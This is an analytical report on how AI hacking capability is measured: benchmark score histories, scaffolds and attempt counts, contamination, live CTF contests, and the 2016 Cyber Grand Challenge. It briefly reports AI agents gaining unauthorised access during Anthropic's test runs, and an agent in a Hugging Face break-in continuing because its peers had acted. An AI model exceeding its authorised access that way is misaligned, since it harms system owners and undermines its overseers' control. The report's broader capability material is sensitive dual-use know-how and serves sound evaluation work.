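Irregular has proposed *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure depends on what counts as a success. For the OpenBSD search, it is just under $20,000 if only the most serious flaw counts, but a few hundred dollars if the several dozen other findings all count too.

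Cost per success also depends on how long each attempt may run. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks this cost first falls as the budget per attempt grows, because short attempts rarely succeed, and later rises, because the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents that had to find their own entry point spread their efforts haphazardly. Each success still cost only $1 to $10, but that was 2 to 2.5 times as much as on single-target challenges.

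What an older model's failure can prove depends on how many times it was run. If a newer model finds a flaw in one run out of a thousand, an older model with the same ability would have a 99% chance of missing it in ten runs. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a success to conclude with 95% confidence that the older model's rate was lower than one in a thousand. At $20 a run, that would cost about $60,000.

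The OpenBSD runs differed from one another, however. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file, and began with the files the model itself had rated most promising. A run that started from the right file probably had a much better chance than one in a thousand. A tester could save money by pointing the older model straight at that file, but a success would show only that the model can recognise the flaw, because the tester would have done part of the search.

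### Several agents

A group of agents can do better than a single agent just because the group uses more tokens. To find out whether cooperation itself helps, researchers have to compare the group with a single agent that is allowed the same total number of tokens.

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) has the most detailed comparison in hacking. It tested five arrangements of agents on 20 small, deliberately flawed programs, using three models, with and without access to the source code, for a total of 120 runs per arrangement. In the table, the cost per run is the published cost per confirmed flaw multiplied by the success rate.

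| Arrangement | Runs that confirmed the flaw | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.03 |
| Three agents working independently | 64.2% | $0.09 |
| Three agents that vote on what to try | 45.8% | $0.10 |
| A planner directing specialists | 36.7% | $0.04 |
| A planner's branch plus a second branch | 51.7% | $0.08 |

David and Gervais set the same limits on each run and describe the budgets as matched, but the three independent agents together cost about three times as much as the single agent. The three agents never communicated, so their advantage came from repeated attempts. If every target were equally hard, three fully independent attempts with a 50.8% success rate each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The actual rate was 64.2%, so real repeated attempts can fall well short of that estimate.

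The arrangements with more coordination did little or no better than the single agent, and all of them cost more. This is weak evidence against cooperation, because the designs were crude. The planner's team tested only its first guess about the flaw, while the single agent worked through a list of guesses. None of the groups could share detailed evidence while they worked.

*When LLMs Team Up* (2026) tested a more elaborate design. Using GPT-5, its team of specialised agents beat a single agent by 28 to 40 percentage points in the reported categories of hacking task. One agent checked the others' work and sent back objections, which may account for part of the gain. The team also finished some types of task in about half the time, but several agents working at once can finish sooner and still use more tokens in total. Without equal total token budgets, the comparison doesn't separate the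 effect of teamwork from the effect of using more tokens.

Researchers outside security have controlled the token budget more carefully. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

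Their explanation comes from information theory. Let *C* be all the information available to a single agent, *M* the messages that a team's members derive from *C*, and *Y* the right answer. Processing *C* cannot add information about *Y*, so *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect reasoner with *C* can therefore do at least as well as one with only *M*.

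The argument assumes that a single agent makes full use of what it has read. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when it doesn't, for instance when the material is long or cluttered. Hacking often produces such material, as in the *Incalmo* experiments, where long command outputs filled the models' working memory. Hacking agents also collect new information as they go, so a team may see more than one agent would. The inequality doesn't cover that case, because it compares only different uses of the same information.

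Whether adding agents helps seems to depend heavily on the type of task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, none of them about hacking. Multi-agent systems ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis that divides easily into parts to 70% worse on planning in which each step depends on the last. Where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, adding agents tended to hurt. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched reasoning budgets on average and describe no token limit for each run.

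If these results carry over to hacking, several agents should help most with searching a large body of code, which is easy to divide among them, and least with a long chain of dependent steps. None of these studies tests this directly by comparing cooperating hacking agents with a single agent on the same total budget. Real incidents can't settle the question either. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that an agent in the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue, but nobody has published a rerun with one agent and the same budget.

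### Rare successes among many runs

One genuine success proves that a system can do something, but is little evidence of how often it would. If two equally able models attempt a task, one 1,000 times and the other ten times, the best of the 1,010 runs has a 99% chance of coming from the first model. If only the best run becomes public, the first model will look far more capable.

McFadyen and colleagues guard against this by counting a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five runs. A model with a 2% chance of success per run would pass that test less than 1% of the time. Requiring two successes works only because the number of runs is small, since the same model would succeed about 20 times in a thousand runs.

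Companies now run so many tests that even very rare events turn up. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents of unauthorised access, involving six runs. It later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. Many of the other runs may have offered no opportunity for unauthorised access, so the small fraction doesn't prove that the models lacked the skill. To estimate typical ability, an analyst would need to know how many runs had a comparable opportunity and how many of those succeeded.

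A single task can give the wrong idea of which model is more capable, even if each model attempts it several times. AISI found that newer models did better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

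## How scores on hacking benchmarks rose

When a hacking benchmark gets a new record score, the model, the scaffold and the number of attempts have usually all changed, and sometimes the set of tasks has too. InterCode-CTF, the high-school-level benchmark used in several of the scaffold experiments, is a good case for trying to separate these changes because one team reran its original agent with newer models before building a better agent.

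### InterCode-CTF from 40% to 95%

Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues published the first result in 2023, in *Language Agents as Hackers*. They gave GPT-4 a command line and ten turns per task, without special tools or a planning step, and it solved 40 of the 100 tasks, each within four turns. When an approach failed, GPT-4 tended to repeat its commands with small changes, and Yang and colleagues concluded that such agents could not do multi-step hacking "out-of-the-box".

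In March 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the next score, which was lower. Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks, or 29%. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the Gemini models, describes CTF tests in which the models had a command line. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), the largest version did only slightly better than an openly available model, Lemur-70B-Chat.

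EnIGMA, with its interactive debugger and server tools, then reached 72%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024) reported 95% with a simpler agent built at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking.

| Result | Model | Agent | Attempts per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | Command line, 10 turns | 1 | 40 of 100 |
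| Phuong and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | Command line | | 24 of 81 |
| EnIGMA, 2024 | | Interactive tools | | 72 of 100 |
| Turtayev and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | Written reasoning before each command, a planning step, 30 turns | 5 | 81 of 85 |

The empty cells are details that Turtayev and colleagues left out when they compared their result with earlier work.

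The scores also cover different sets of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade dropped 15 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were unavailable, two needed a model that could see images, and one had an answer that no longer matched the website it came from. EnIGMA's 72% counts all 100 tasks, so its score on the 85 that Palisade used was between 67% (if it solved all 15 dropped tasks) and 85% (if it solved none of them). Palisade's lead on those tasks was therefore between 10 and 28 percentage points. DeepMind's exclusions are harder to reconstruct, because the list Palisade gives for them would leave 78 tasks, not 81.

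### How much came from the model, the agent and the extra tries

Turtayev and colleagues first ran three models with the original ten-turn design on their 85 tasks:

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 43 |
| o1-preview | 49 | |

GPT-4o, the newer model which produced most of the 95% result, did much worse here than GPT-4, so swapping it into the old agent would have lowered the record score.

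With Palisade's new agent, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks in five attempts while doing its own planning, 36 more than it had solved in ten attempts with the old design. Extra attempts therefore can't explain that gain. Having o1-preview do the planning added two more tasks. GPT-4o's rise from 26 tasks to 81 breaks down, in this order, into 17 from extra attempts, 36 from the new agent and 2 from the stronger planner.

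Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite the GPT-4o-only score as a sign that earlier tests had underestimated models. They compare it with the original 40%, which they attribute to GPT-4o, although Yang and colleagues used GPT-4. Comparing it with GPT-4o's own starting point of 26 tasks would have made their case stronger.

Palisade's ablation started from the full agent, with five attempts per task, and changed one thing at a time.

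| Change | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Smaller GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o | 71 |
| No enforced format for the model's output | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No added software packages | 78 |
| Much shorter time limit for each command | 78 |
| GPT-4o instead of o1-preview for planning | 79 |

No single change in the ablation lowered the score to anywhere near the old design's 43. Either the parts can largely substitute for one another, or most of the gain came from something the ablation never removed. The most likely candidate is the written reasoning before each command, which Turtayev and colleagues call their most significant improvement. Without an enforced output format, the model lost eight tasks, though it presumably knew no less about hacking in those runs, which suggests that the score depends on more than that knowledge.

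The ablation doesn't vary the number of attempts either. With the old design, nine extra attempts let GPT-4 solve 13 more tasks and GPT-4o solve 17 more, but the final agent failed so few tasks that extra attempts may have helped it less.

The most useful missing test is a run of the 2023 GPT-4 in the new agent. If it had solved nearly as many tasks as GPT-4o, almost the whole rise from 40 to 81 would be due to better elicitation. GPT-4o's results make that plausible, but GPT-4o may have made better use of the new agent than GPT-4 would have, and the enforced output format was a GPT-4o feature.

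Palisade also developed the agent on the same tasks it used for scoring. The team read the logs, installed software the model had tried to use, and tried another design on the unsolved tasks. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do on those tasks, but it makes the 95% score a poor forecast of performance on new ones.

### Cybench and NYU CTF Bench

Cybench appeared in August 2024 with far more room at the top. The first human team to solve each of its 40 tasks took anywhere from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. As *Cybench* reports, no model at launch solved a task without hints if the first human team had needed more than 11 minutes. Within two years the benchmark was full:

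| Model released | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cybench's own agent | 17.5% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Public leaderboard | 38% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Public leaderboard | 55% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's test, ten attempts per task | 76.5% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's test, single attempts, 35 tasks | 89% |
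| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's test, single attempts, 35 tasks | 100% |

The two scores for Sonnet 4.5 differ by 21.5 points although the model is the same. Between the leaderboard entries for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which TakeOverBench lists with release dates, the score rose 17 points in four months. Comparing Opus 4's leaderboard score with Sonnet 4.5's ten-attempt score would make Claude's hacking ability appear to have doubled over the same period.

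Even the leaderboard may include scores from different scaffolds. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) labels all the scores it takes from the leaderboard as runs of Cybench's original agent. But Irregular, which charts Cybench's own data in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, notes that the results come from developers' reports on subsets of the tasks "or are otherwise verified". The chart rises from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular adds that some older models' scores have come down because of contamination, which would make the rise look steeper.

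Lin and colleagues ran one clean comparison of two scaffolds, using GPT-5 with both. On short puzzles, Cybench's agent scored 45.9% and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, scored 48.6%. Those percentages fit 17 and 18 solved tasks out of 37, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. The gap was much larger in a long search of a live university network of about 8,000 machines, where GPT-5 earned 53.2 points for its findings with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with Cybench's agent. This was partly because ARTEMIS kept working for the full ten hours, while Cybench's agent stopped in under two.

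The latest Cybench scores depend on how attempts are counted. AI World reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved about 100% of tasks when given 30 attempts at each. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's later test report on Mythos Preview, lists the same model at 100% on single attempts. These are very different claims, because a model with a one-in-seven chance of solving each task would solve about 99% of them in 30 independent attempts. Anthropic's runs also leave out five tasks for technical reasons, so a model with a perfect score may be able to solve only 87.5% of the full benchmark. According to AI World, Anthropic had already called Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in its report on Opus 4.6.

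Scores on NYU CTF Bench, which has 200 tasks from a university competition held between 2017 and 2023, took longer to rise. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran many models in one scaffold with 40 turns per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16.7% of the 192 tasks they could set up, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 18.2%. In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 59% of all 200 tasks.

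That 41-point rise reflects the combined effects of newer models, a scaffold in which several agents work together, and an environment with over 100 hacking tools installed. A controlled test in the later study found that the environment added 9.5 points, but the scaffold's contribution is unknown.

Scores are much easier to compare within each of these two studies than across them. Zhuo and colleagues also fine-tuned a freely available model, Qwen3-32B, on 486 records of successful hacking runs. Its score in the same scaffold rose from 65.9% to 83.5% on InterCode-CTF and from 4.7% to 10.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Because the model needed so little training, the gain could reasonably count as elicitation.

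### The benchmarks in use in 2026

Scores on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known flaws in real software, are already close to the ceiling. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, listed Mythos Preview at 83.1%, GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.8%. Another site, Tech Jack Solutions, lists Opus 4.8 at 67%. It warns that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on all 1,507 tasks, while CyberGym's creators used a subset of 300. Published scores for Opus 4.8 alone differ by almost 12 points, so the 1.3-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 means very little.

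Two benchmarks from May 2026 go further and require a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Every model gets the same scaffold and up to 300 turns, which makes this about as fair a comparison of models as the public benchmarks offer. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, control of the whole V8 process, on 21 flaws. No other model did so under those conditions, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

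ExploitGym has 898 tasks based on repaired flaws and gives each model two hours with its developer's recommended scaffold. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks (17%) and Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview's total rises to 226 if successes through other flaws also count. Both models used Anthropic's Claude Code, so their scores are comparable, but a score for another company's model also reflects that company's scaffold. Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks benchmark records, still listed 157 as the best ExploitGym result in June 2026.

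The newest figures come from Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and repairing security flaws. On November 5, 2026, a model called Wonder led with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%. The top eight models were within about five points of each other, although their cost per task ranged from $0.05 to $5.11. The models may be about equally good at this kind of work, or the tasks they still fail may be faulty or far harder than the rest, which would keep the scores close even if the models differed a good deal.

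Elicitation can also saturate a benchmark. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of further training and human expertise (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*).

### Contamination, broken tasks and ceilings

Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Turtayev and colleagues suspected it on InterCode-CTF because an agent using an older model sometimes produced flags that belonged to other tasks. They prompted their own agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Removing those nine would leave 72 of 76 tasks solved, still 95%, so memorised flags can't account for the result. However, this check would miss contamination from published solutions if the model could reproduce the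 method but not the flag.

Zhuo and colleagues measured how much a published solution can help. They found at least one public write-up for 150 of 658 other CTF challenges and put a write-up, with the flag removed, in the prompt. Six models then solved an average of 217 challenges, up from 168. A write-up in the prompt is probably more useful than one seen once in training, so this increase likely overstates the effect of contamination.

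Contamination also tends to favour newer models. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks came out after December 2023, the training cutoff for most of the models tested at launch, but a model trained in 2025 could have seen every task and many solutions. An old public benchmark may therefore exaggerate the gap between an old model and a new one, even with the same scaffold and budget. Cheng and colleagues avoided this in another test by using 12 thefts from blockchain programs, all reported after the training cutoff of every model tested. Mythos Preview reproduced all 12, so the test could not measure any further improvement.

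Broken tasks usually push scores down. If the 15 tasks that Palisade dropped were impossible for everyone, no agent could have scored above 85% on the full InterCode-CTF. Repairing or excluding such tasks raises scores, which looks like progress in the models. To guard against this, Cybench includes a working solution for each task, which a program runs to check that the task can still be solved.

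Task length also limits what these benchmarks can measure. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts InterCode-CTF's tasks at between 4.5 and 41 minutes of skilled human work, and CyberGym's at up to 6.5 hours. An agent that could manage a week-long operation would score no higher on either benchmark than one that could manage only a day-long operation. Doroshenko reports that Opus 4.6 solved every InterCode-CTF task in one set of single-attempt tests, so that benchmark can't measure how much better later models are.

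### Private tasks

Irregular keeps its *Atomic Tasks* secret so that models can't have trained on the answers. Each tests a basic skill, such as analysing a cipher or exploiting a program, and experts write them to avoid overlap with public challenges. Models' success rates on the hard tier stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn.

Keeping the tests secret makes contamination an unlikely explanation for that jump, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Each point on Irregular's curve averages the best models available at the time, and the scaffolds changed too. Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, better training data, and changes in scaffolding and tools. Its curve is good evidence that whole systems improved quickly, but much weaker evidence of how much of that improvement came from the models.

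Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* extends the approach to whole operations. Its designers study a real incident, map the choices open to the attacker, and build a new network around them with working defences and simulated employees. In June 2026 the best of nine models, Claude Mythos 5, succeeded 36.7% of the time, according to Doroshenko. Irregular acknowledges that simulations can't fully reproduce real systems. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for faults, as they can with public ones.

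AISI makes a cleaner comparison on 70 tasks of its own by giving each model five attempts, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The openly available GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the strongest models released four months earlier. The low token limit probably understates what every model can do on long tasks.

Some tests now require models to find zero-days. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model, tested without the public product's safeguards, found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. The model still had clear trouble with hardened targets and with keeping a long operation coherent.

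### Live contests

A live contest provides both new tasks and human opponents. Programs had competed against each other in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, but Palisade's contest of March 14–16, 2025 pitted AI agents against human teams. It had 20 challenges, and anyone could enter an agent. Petrov and Volkov set the difficulty so that Palisade's own agent, whose design had scored 95% on InterCode-CTF, would solve about half.

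Four of the seven AI entries solved 19 challenges, while Palisade's earlier agent solved 14. The best entry finished 20th among 403 registered teams. The open invitation was a way to elicit ability, and with $7,500 in prizes it attracted agents that did far better than the organisers had expected. One of the four took about 500 hours to develop, another took 17, and a third was an ordinary copy of Claude Code with instructions for CTFs. The descriptions of the entries don't give model versions, so some of Palisade's underestimate may have come from using an older model rather than a weaker agent. The results of an open competition also depend on who enters. Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that sell offensive AI, and all nine declined or didn't reply.

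A week later, the same Claude Code entry solved only 5 of 62 challenges in Cyber Apocalypse, a contest with 8,129 teams. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with an outside machine, which Palisade's set-up didn't support. The best AI entry, CAI, solved 20 challenges and finished 859th. But *CAI* (2025) says that its developers switched it off after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, although the contest ran for days. Petrov and Volkov's report that the best AI beat 90% of teams therefore understates what CAI could have done.

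At a later university contest, Tang, Janis and colleagues tried every combination of four agents and three Claude models on 17 unpublished challenges, allowing each combination up to three attempts per challenge (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026).

| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench's agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NYU's CTF agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
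| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The strongest combination of model and agent solved 11 more challenges than the weakest. Changing only the model added two, as did changing only the agent. The other seven came only from changing both.

In Tang and colleagues' results, the model and the agent seem to matter about equally, although they call the model the dominant bottleneck. Averaged over agents, the success rate ranges from 15% with Haiku 3.5 to 49% with Sonnet 4.5. Averaged over models, it ranges from 12% with Cybench's agent to 49% with the proprietary one. These results come from only 17 challenges, and the models' budgets differed, from at most $5 per attempt for Haiku 3.5 to $20 for Opus 4.1.

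Sonnet 4.5 with Cybench's agent solved 18% of these new challenges, while Lin and colleagues list 55% for the same model and agent on Cybench. The new challenges may be harder, but contamination or a better scaffold could also have raised the Cybench leaderboard score.

The strongest combination earned enough points for second place among the human teams and cost about $95. Its developers then returned to the five unsolved challenges and gave the agent occasional human help. With that help, the agent solved two more, which would have been enough to win. In one of them, it had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, and a person told it to read the code instead.

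By 2026 the human teams were using agents too. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes the contest at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, where 16 teams solved every challenge. A year earlier, only the winners had come close to doing so. The top ten teams had automated the whole process, and speed broke the ties, so teams that could afford more agents had an advantage. The company's player, who had finished fifth playing alone in 2025, expected to place about 75th without AI.

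According to Include Security, AI still can't solve most challenges on its own at DEF CON or hxp, two of the most difficult contests, although it had reportedly solved hxp's cryptography challenges by December 2025. At easier contests, a team's solving time no longer shows how long the work takes people without AI. Cybench could use solving times to rate its tasks because they came from contests held between 2022 and 2024, but a benchmark built from BSidesSF 2026 couldn't do the same.

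## The Cyber Grand Challenge: autonomous hacking without language models

Computers found, exploited and repaired software flaws without human help years before language models could. The best-documented case is the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. According to *CGC*, DARPA's summary of the programme, over 100 teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems attacked one another on an isolated network. DARPA released the contest data and one finalist released its code, so outsiders can examine how much of the result came from new techniques and how much from the contest's rules and environment.

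### The contest

The final ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of the event. Most rounds had 15 programs in play, each with at least one flaw. The systems received the compiled programs without the source code. A system had to find a flaw, prove it by exploiting rivals' copies of the program, and patch its own copy. Rivals could download the patched copy and look for a way around the repair.

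The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. Programs use system calls to get services from the operating system, such as sending data or reserving memory. DECREE had only seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux, and it had no files. Team Shellphish, whose system Mechanical Phish finished third, wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that many of its members considered DECREE "the biggest thing that made the CGC possible".

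Even so, the finalists exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, according to Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017), in *Rise of the HaCRS*.

### Old techniques in a new combination

The finalists relied mainly on two techniques. The first, *fuzzing*, means running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. A modern fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it further, so it gradually reaches deeper code. Fuzzing is fast, but it gets stuck at checks that random changes rarely satisfy.

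*Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra. It follows a path through the program, collects the conditions that the input must meet to stay on that path, and solves them. Suppose a program reaches a flaw only if three times the input, plus one, equals 3,001. A fuzzer guessing 32-bit numbers at random has about a one in four billion chance of finding the right input on each try, while symbolic execution solves the equation and gets 1,000. Its weakness is that the number of paths grows quickly, with just thirty independent yes-or-no checks producing about a billion.

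Both techniques existed before the contest. Every finalist used the same free fuzzer, AFL. Mayhem, the winner, came out of more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon University, as its co-creator recounts in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018). ForAllSecure, the company behind Mayhem, then spent two years extending it for the contest, according to its *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*.

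According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, researchers had mostly not joined the techniques into a system that worked from start to finish. In a typical combination, the fuzzer runs until it gets stuck on a check, symbolic execution works out an input that passes it, and the fuzzer carries on from there. In a later test on 85 of the contest's programs, Mechanical Phish's version found flaws in 36, compared with 28 for the fuzzer alone.

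Credit for the bugs Mayhem found is harder to divide. Fuzzing found 67% of them and symbolic execution 33%, but Brumley explains that symbolic execution had often led the fuzzer to the right part of the program first. The same problem arises in dividing credit between a model and a scaffold that work well only together.

The rest of the system had to do the work of a human team's captain, such as choosing which programs to work on, deciding whether a patch's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and recovering from failures. The hardware was also large. In *DARPA's Machine Challenge Solves CrackAddr Puzzle*, Kerner describes the finalists as supercomputers and reports that the contest helped solve a decade-old puzzle about detecting one type of flaw. The combination of hardware and software therefore produced some new technical results, but no published test separates their effects.

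### How the rules shaped the ranking

In each round, a system's score for each program was

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed or broke the program. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the system's copy that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the system exploited. A perfect system would therefore earn 400 points per program per round. A system that did nothing would earn 200, or 100 if a rival had a working exploit. Deploying a patch took the program offline for a round, so the system earned no points for that program during that round.

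Most programs were never exploited, so a system that did nothing would have scored well. A pseudonymous blogger, fuzyll (2016), used DARPA's data to calculate that score. The table combines this estimate with the official scores and Team Shellphish's counts of exploited programs and of flags stolen from rivals.

| System | Points | Programs exploited | Flags captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 187 |
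| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 214 |
| *Idle system (estimate)* | 258,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 265 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 392 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 22 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 210 |

An idle system would have finished third and won $750,000. Team Shellphish made a similar calculation but assumed that a program, once exploited, stayed exploitable for as long as it was in play. Under that assumption, an idle system would have scored 255,678 and still finished third.

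The idle system might have placed lower. As fuzyll points out, some exploits may have failed in the contest only because every rival had already patched the flaw, and those exploits would have worked on a system that never patched. The idle system would lose 100 points per round for each such case. By fuzyll's estimate, 41 more cases among the contest's 1,422 combinations of program and round would put it behind Mechanical Phish, while by Team Shellphish's estimate 13 would be enough. Even a fairly pessimistic correction would keep its score within the range of the contestants' scores.

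The same rule explains how Mayhem won while broken. It did well in the first third of the contest, and its long inactivity later lost it few points. It captured its last flag in round 49 and did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, because it was taking too long to receive data, according to fuzyll. In fuzyll's round-by-round figures, Mayhem was about 11,700 points ahead of the idle system after the first 30 rounds and finished about 11,500 ahead. From round 71 to round 94, it scored exactly the same as the idle system in each round. Second-placed Xandra gained only about 1,700 points on it over the last 30 rounds.

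Mechanical Phish exploited more programs and captured more flags than any other system, but it finished third. Its developers, Team Shellphish, had set it to patch nearly everything, and it lost about 17,000 points while patched programs were offline. The team recalculated its score under other strategies. If it had never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each program only after attacking it, it would have scored 271,506 and won. These estimates hold only if the other systems would have behaved the same way, but they suggest that the same technical ability could have placed first, second or third depending on the patching strategy.

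Engineering faults also hid some ability. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. One cause was a stray line of code that made it skip every challenge with several programs. METR would probably call this a "spurious" failure, since it isn't evidence about whether the techniques could have worked.

The scoring was also noisy. Before any team could have patched anything, the average availability score already differed by 1.6 percentage points between the luckiest and unluckiest teams. Swapping those two teams' luck would have shifted their relative scores by 3.2%, which is more than the gap between second and third place but not enough to move Mayhem out of first place.

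For these reasons, the ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at finding and exploiting flaws. Mayhem exploited the most programs before it stalled, and Mechanical Phish exploited the most overall. In *DARPA CGC Recap*, a contributor to the security mailing list Dailydave recalled that some teams had no idea why their systems had acted as they did, in some cases because they had kept too few logs.

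### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem then played against human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the hacking conference held in Las Vegas the same week. It came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368 and the winner, PPP, had 113,555. DARPA's programme manager had said beforehand that any finish but last "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

The organisers based the game on the CGC so that a machine could take part, as Mayhem's team captain, Alex Rebert, explains in ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*. The human teams had to attack and defend DECREE programs, according to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest, also adopted the CGC's practice of sharing every team's patches and recommended DARPA's network software as a starting point for writing firewall rules. Mayhem was therefore playing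 in the environment it had been built for, while the human teams had to learn that environment.

Mayhem finished last, less than 2% behind the next team. LegitBS (2016) noted that it had often pulled ahead of human teams during the game, and according to Brumley, it was beating some of them on two of the three days. But if the game also kept the CGC's scoring formula, every team would have earned a large share of its points just by keeping its programs running, and the totals would make Mayhem look closer to the human teams than it was.

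It is also unclear how well the result reflects Mayhem's ability. LegitBS discovered during the event that its software was not rerunning successful exploits in later rounds, and corrected the scores afterwards. The documented breakdown, in which Mayhem received data too slowly, happened during the CGC. Neither LegitBS's score announcement nor Brumley's article mentions whether similar trouble affected Mayhem at DEF CON.

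Brumley, who also mentored PPP, saw people and machines succeed at different things. At one point, PPP suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. People were better at deciding where to look and at inventing kinds of attack that nobody had programmed into a machine.

### Adding untrained people

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Mechanical Phish, then tested how much a little human judgement would add. They used 85 CGC programs that people could operate by typing text. Whenever the automated tools needed new inputs, the team's system, HaCRS, prompted people to use the program in ways nobody had tried yet. Most of these helpers were hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and needed no knowledge of computing. Five computer science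 students also took part.

| Automated tools | Flaws found without helpers | Flaws found with helpers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 28 | 48 |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 56 |

The helpers raised the full system's total from 36 flaws to 56, an increase of 55%. Without the tools, the untrained workers found none, and the single flaw in the top row came from a student. With fuzzing, the helpers added 20 flaws whether or not symbolic execution was also used. Symbolic execution added 8 with or without the helpers. The people's contribution in this experiment is therefore easy to separate from that of symbolic execution, but not from that of the fuzzer, because the people found almost nothing without it.

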